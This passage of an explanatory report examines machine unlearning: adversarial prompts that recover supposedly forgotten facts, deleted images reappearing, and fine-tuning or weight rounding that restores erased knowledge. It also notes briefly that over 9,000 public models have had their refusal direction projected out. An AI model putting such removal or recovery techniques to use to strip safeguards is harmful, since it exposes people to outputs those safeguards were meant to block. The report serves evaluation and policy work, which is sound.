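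A negative result like this is hard to interpret because, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. Researchers can inspect the weights directly in very small networks, such as the two-layer one in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, but large models are too complex for this.

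### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested the second claim directly in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research presented the work to a wider audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

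Four of the methods fine-tune the model. The other two leave its weights unchanged and add to the prompt instead. SPUL adds learned vectors, and ICUL adds worked examples. A higher forget quality means a closer match to a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. The recovery rate is the share of answers to adversarial prompts that an automatic judge counted as leaks.

| Method | Changes the weights | Forget quality, 1% of authors | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Recovery rate |
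|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Yes | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Yes | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Yes | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | No | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | No | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO has an almost perfect forget quality at 1%, yet its recovery rate is only about 13 points below that of a model that has unlearned nothing. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of prompt, ranging from 45% to 95% across the four methods. Different methods often leaked on different questions, so a test of one method doesn't reliably predict the results for another.

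The recovery rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. When a person checked ten answers, the judge was right about seven. It missed one real leak and counted two wrong answers as leaks. One of the wrong answers listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, yet the judge scored it 0.739, well above the 0.2 threshold for a leak. Some right answers are also easy to guess, including the paper's main example of recovery, that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

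A model that had never read about these authors might therefore score well above zero. Gupta and colleagues compare their results only with the model before unlearning. Some leaks are unmistakable, though, as when the model, after NPO, reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing.

Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. This figure uses a different measure, word overlap with the reference answer, so it is not directly comparable. The rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, perhaps partly because answers in other scripts share few words with an English reference.

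The adversarial tests covered 40 questions about two authors. They left out SPUL and ICUL because both had done badly on ordinary questions, so the study gives no recovery rate for any method that leaves the weights unchanged. None of the six methods is a projection. The study does show that a nearly perfect score on ordinary questions is not evidence for the second claim.

### Reappearance after later updates

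A feature can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 300 photographs, one after another, from a diffusion model that generates faces without a text prompt. They counted a photograph as forgotten if the similarity between the model's reconstruction and the original was below 0.7, then checked whether it stayed forgotten as later deletions changed the model. Their own method is called LASTING.

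| Method | Similarity just after deletion | Reappeared after 50 deletions | Reappeared after 300 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.29 | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 12.3% | 53.9% |
| ReTrack | 0.35 | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| FU | 0.22 | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| Prompt-Free | 0.38 | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| LASTING | 0.24 | 0.0% | 3.1% |

The similarities are averages from the run of 300 deletions. EraseDiff looked best immediately after each deletion, but more than half of the photographs it had removed came back. The model's remaining ability to remove noise from slightly altered versions of a deleted photograph was a better warning sign. LASTING therefore searches for the altered version that the model denoises best and deletes that instead.

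All six methods use fine-tuning to delete single training images. A smaller test in the same paper, on 30 memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, did not include projection either.

An engineer who keeps the original weights can prevent later removals from undoing earlier ones by computing a single projection for all the directions removed so far. Each new request then leaves the earlier directions at zero. Applying separate projections in turn can restore part of an earlier direction, as with SAFER. Any update that changes how the model represents the feature is a bigger problem, because the old directions may no longer capture it and the engineer has to estimate them again.

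### Residual knowledge near forgotten examples

Slightly altered inputs can also expose what remains after unlearning. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers, not generative models. They call it "residual knowledge" when an unlearned classifier still recognises a slightly altered version of a forgotten image, but a classifier retrained without that image does not. On CIFAR-10, changes of about 0.03 in size revealed residual knowledge for more than 7% of the forgotten images.

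They also prove that some disagreement between the two classifiers is unavoidable. The proof starts from a common guarantee, which requires that for any set of outcomes $T$,

$$\Pr[M \in T] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A \in T] + \delta.$$

Here $M$ is the unlearned model and $A$ the retrained one. A matching limit applies in the other direction, and smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ make the models more alike. For inputs with very many dimensions, the chance that the two models disagree on an image or on some slightly altered version of it is then at least about

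$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\epsilon}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 3%. The word "unavoidable" overstates the result, which assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like photographs. The models can also disagree in either direction, so a disagreement does not always mean that the unlearned model has kept something.

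The experiments are more useful for testing a projection. If a speech model must not imitate a certain person, the test set should include slightly altered recordings of that person as well as the clean recording used to make the edit.

### Hosted and released models

On a hosted service, users never see the weights, so the first two claims matter most. An inference-time edit can support them, but only while the operator keeps it running, because the original model remains on the operator's servers. If a software update drops the edit, or a second version of the service runs without it, the feature comes back immediately and at full strength. The operator should rerun the removal tests after every release.

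When a company releases the weights, the fourth claim matters too. A weight edit travels with the file, but further training can overwrite it. Suppose the edited matrix $W'$ gives no response along the removed direction $u$, so $W'u = 0$. One step of ordinary training on an input $h$ subtracts $\eta\, g h^{\top}$ from the matrix, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output and $\eta$ is the step size. The response becomes

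$$(W' - \eta\, g h^{\top})\,u = -\eta\,(h^{\top}u)\,g.$$

After fine-tuning, the layer's response to $u$ is usually no longer zero if the training inputs have a component along $u$. The new response may restore the feature, depending on the training examples, and the projection does not prevent this. A company that fine-tunes its own model can keep the response at zero by also projecting the layer's inputs during training, but someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to do so.

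*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning aimed at undoing them. Gao and colleagues add that simple fine-tuning can accidentally restore erased concepts.

These tests are easy to misread because a model that seems to recover a style may be learning it anew. If an edited model reproduces Van Gogh's style after someone fine-tunes it on his paintings, the result may show only that the model can learn a style. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model and so may hide real unlearning. A 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 新智元 describes, mostly avoids this problem. They retrained language models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be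 inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The corresponding test for image models would compare how quickly an edited model and a model never trained on the style learn to reproduce it.

A released model can change without further training, because people often compress language models by rounding their weights. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 finding that rounding to 4 bits restored a substantial part of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Rounding could also partly undo a projection. For example, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and let one row of the weights be $(2, 1)$, which gives a response of 2 along $u$. Projection changes the row to $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the response drops to zero. Rounding each weight to the nearest half then gives $(1, -0.5)$, with a response of 0.2, a tenth of the original. A company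 that expects users to compress its model should test compressed versions too.

Projection can also remove safety behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 public models whose names indicate that the direction behind refusals has been removed.

### Claims of erasure under privacy law

A person who asks a company to erase their data may care about what the model contains as well as what it produces. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a meeting of researchers and data protection regulators held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. They warn that suppressing outputs cannot replace removing training data when the law concerns what the model learned from. Retraining without the data does not guarantee that the unwanted output stops. Bogen and colleagues describe similar mismatches between technical methods and policy aims.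 The two sources are not fully independent, since A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote that paper, attended the meeting.

The report takes no position on whether a model contains personal information, and the answer affects how far a projection can satisfy a person's deletion request. If a regulator decides that the weights contain personal data, an inference-time projection leaves all of it in place. A weight edit changes some of the weights, but nobody can show that it removed that person's data and nothing else. If only outputs count, a projection that passes thorough tests would come much closer to meeting the request.

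The word "unlearning" reveals little about what a company has done. According to Gray and Smith, the stricter definition covers retraining and changes to the weights, while the broader one also includes suppression that leaves the model unchanged. A projection written into the weights would meet the stricter definition, but the same projection applied during generation would not, even if the outputs were identical.

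Information that a model can infer from other facts is even harder to erase. In the report's example, one sentence says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John's house is in Washington. Together they reveal where Lucy will be. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that such related facts can greatly weaken unlearning, even when the model holds them with low confidence. Projecting out one fact leaves the related facts available, so the model could still infer the one that was removed.

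Suppression may also require a company to keep data about the person who opted out. TruS, for example, needs a recording of the speaker's voice, and the service has to recognise that speaker later. The company should explain this before it accepts the request.

A company could reasonably say that its service did not produce a person's voice in 3,000 specified trials, but it should not say that it has erased the person's data from the model. One expert at the meeting made the related point that tests of behaviour give a probability rather than a yes or no.

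### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, only the model's output matters. A parent who doesn't want a children's drawing app to show nudity has little reason to care whether the model could draw it under other conditions. Someone who doesn't want a speech service to imitate their voice needs the imitation to stop, and retraining the model without their recordings barely changes how well it can imitate them. In both cases, successful suppression does more good than deleting training data would.

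Researchers at the Future of Privacy Forum's meeting disagreed about how to define unlearning, but they agreed that retraining, weight edits and suppression all have a role. In mid-2025, most developers were using suppression filters, and none were routinely using retraining or weight edits. At least one expert objected that users can get around filters and that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally produces.

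That objection matters most when others can obtain the model or when a single leak does serious harm. A cartoon character that slips through once in a thousand images does little harm to a hosted service. Instructions for a dangerous weapon can do serious harm if they leak even once, and the model may still contain them after an operator uses projection to block them.
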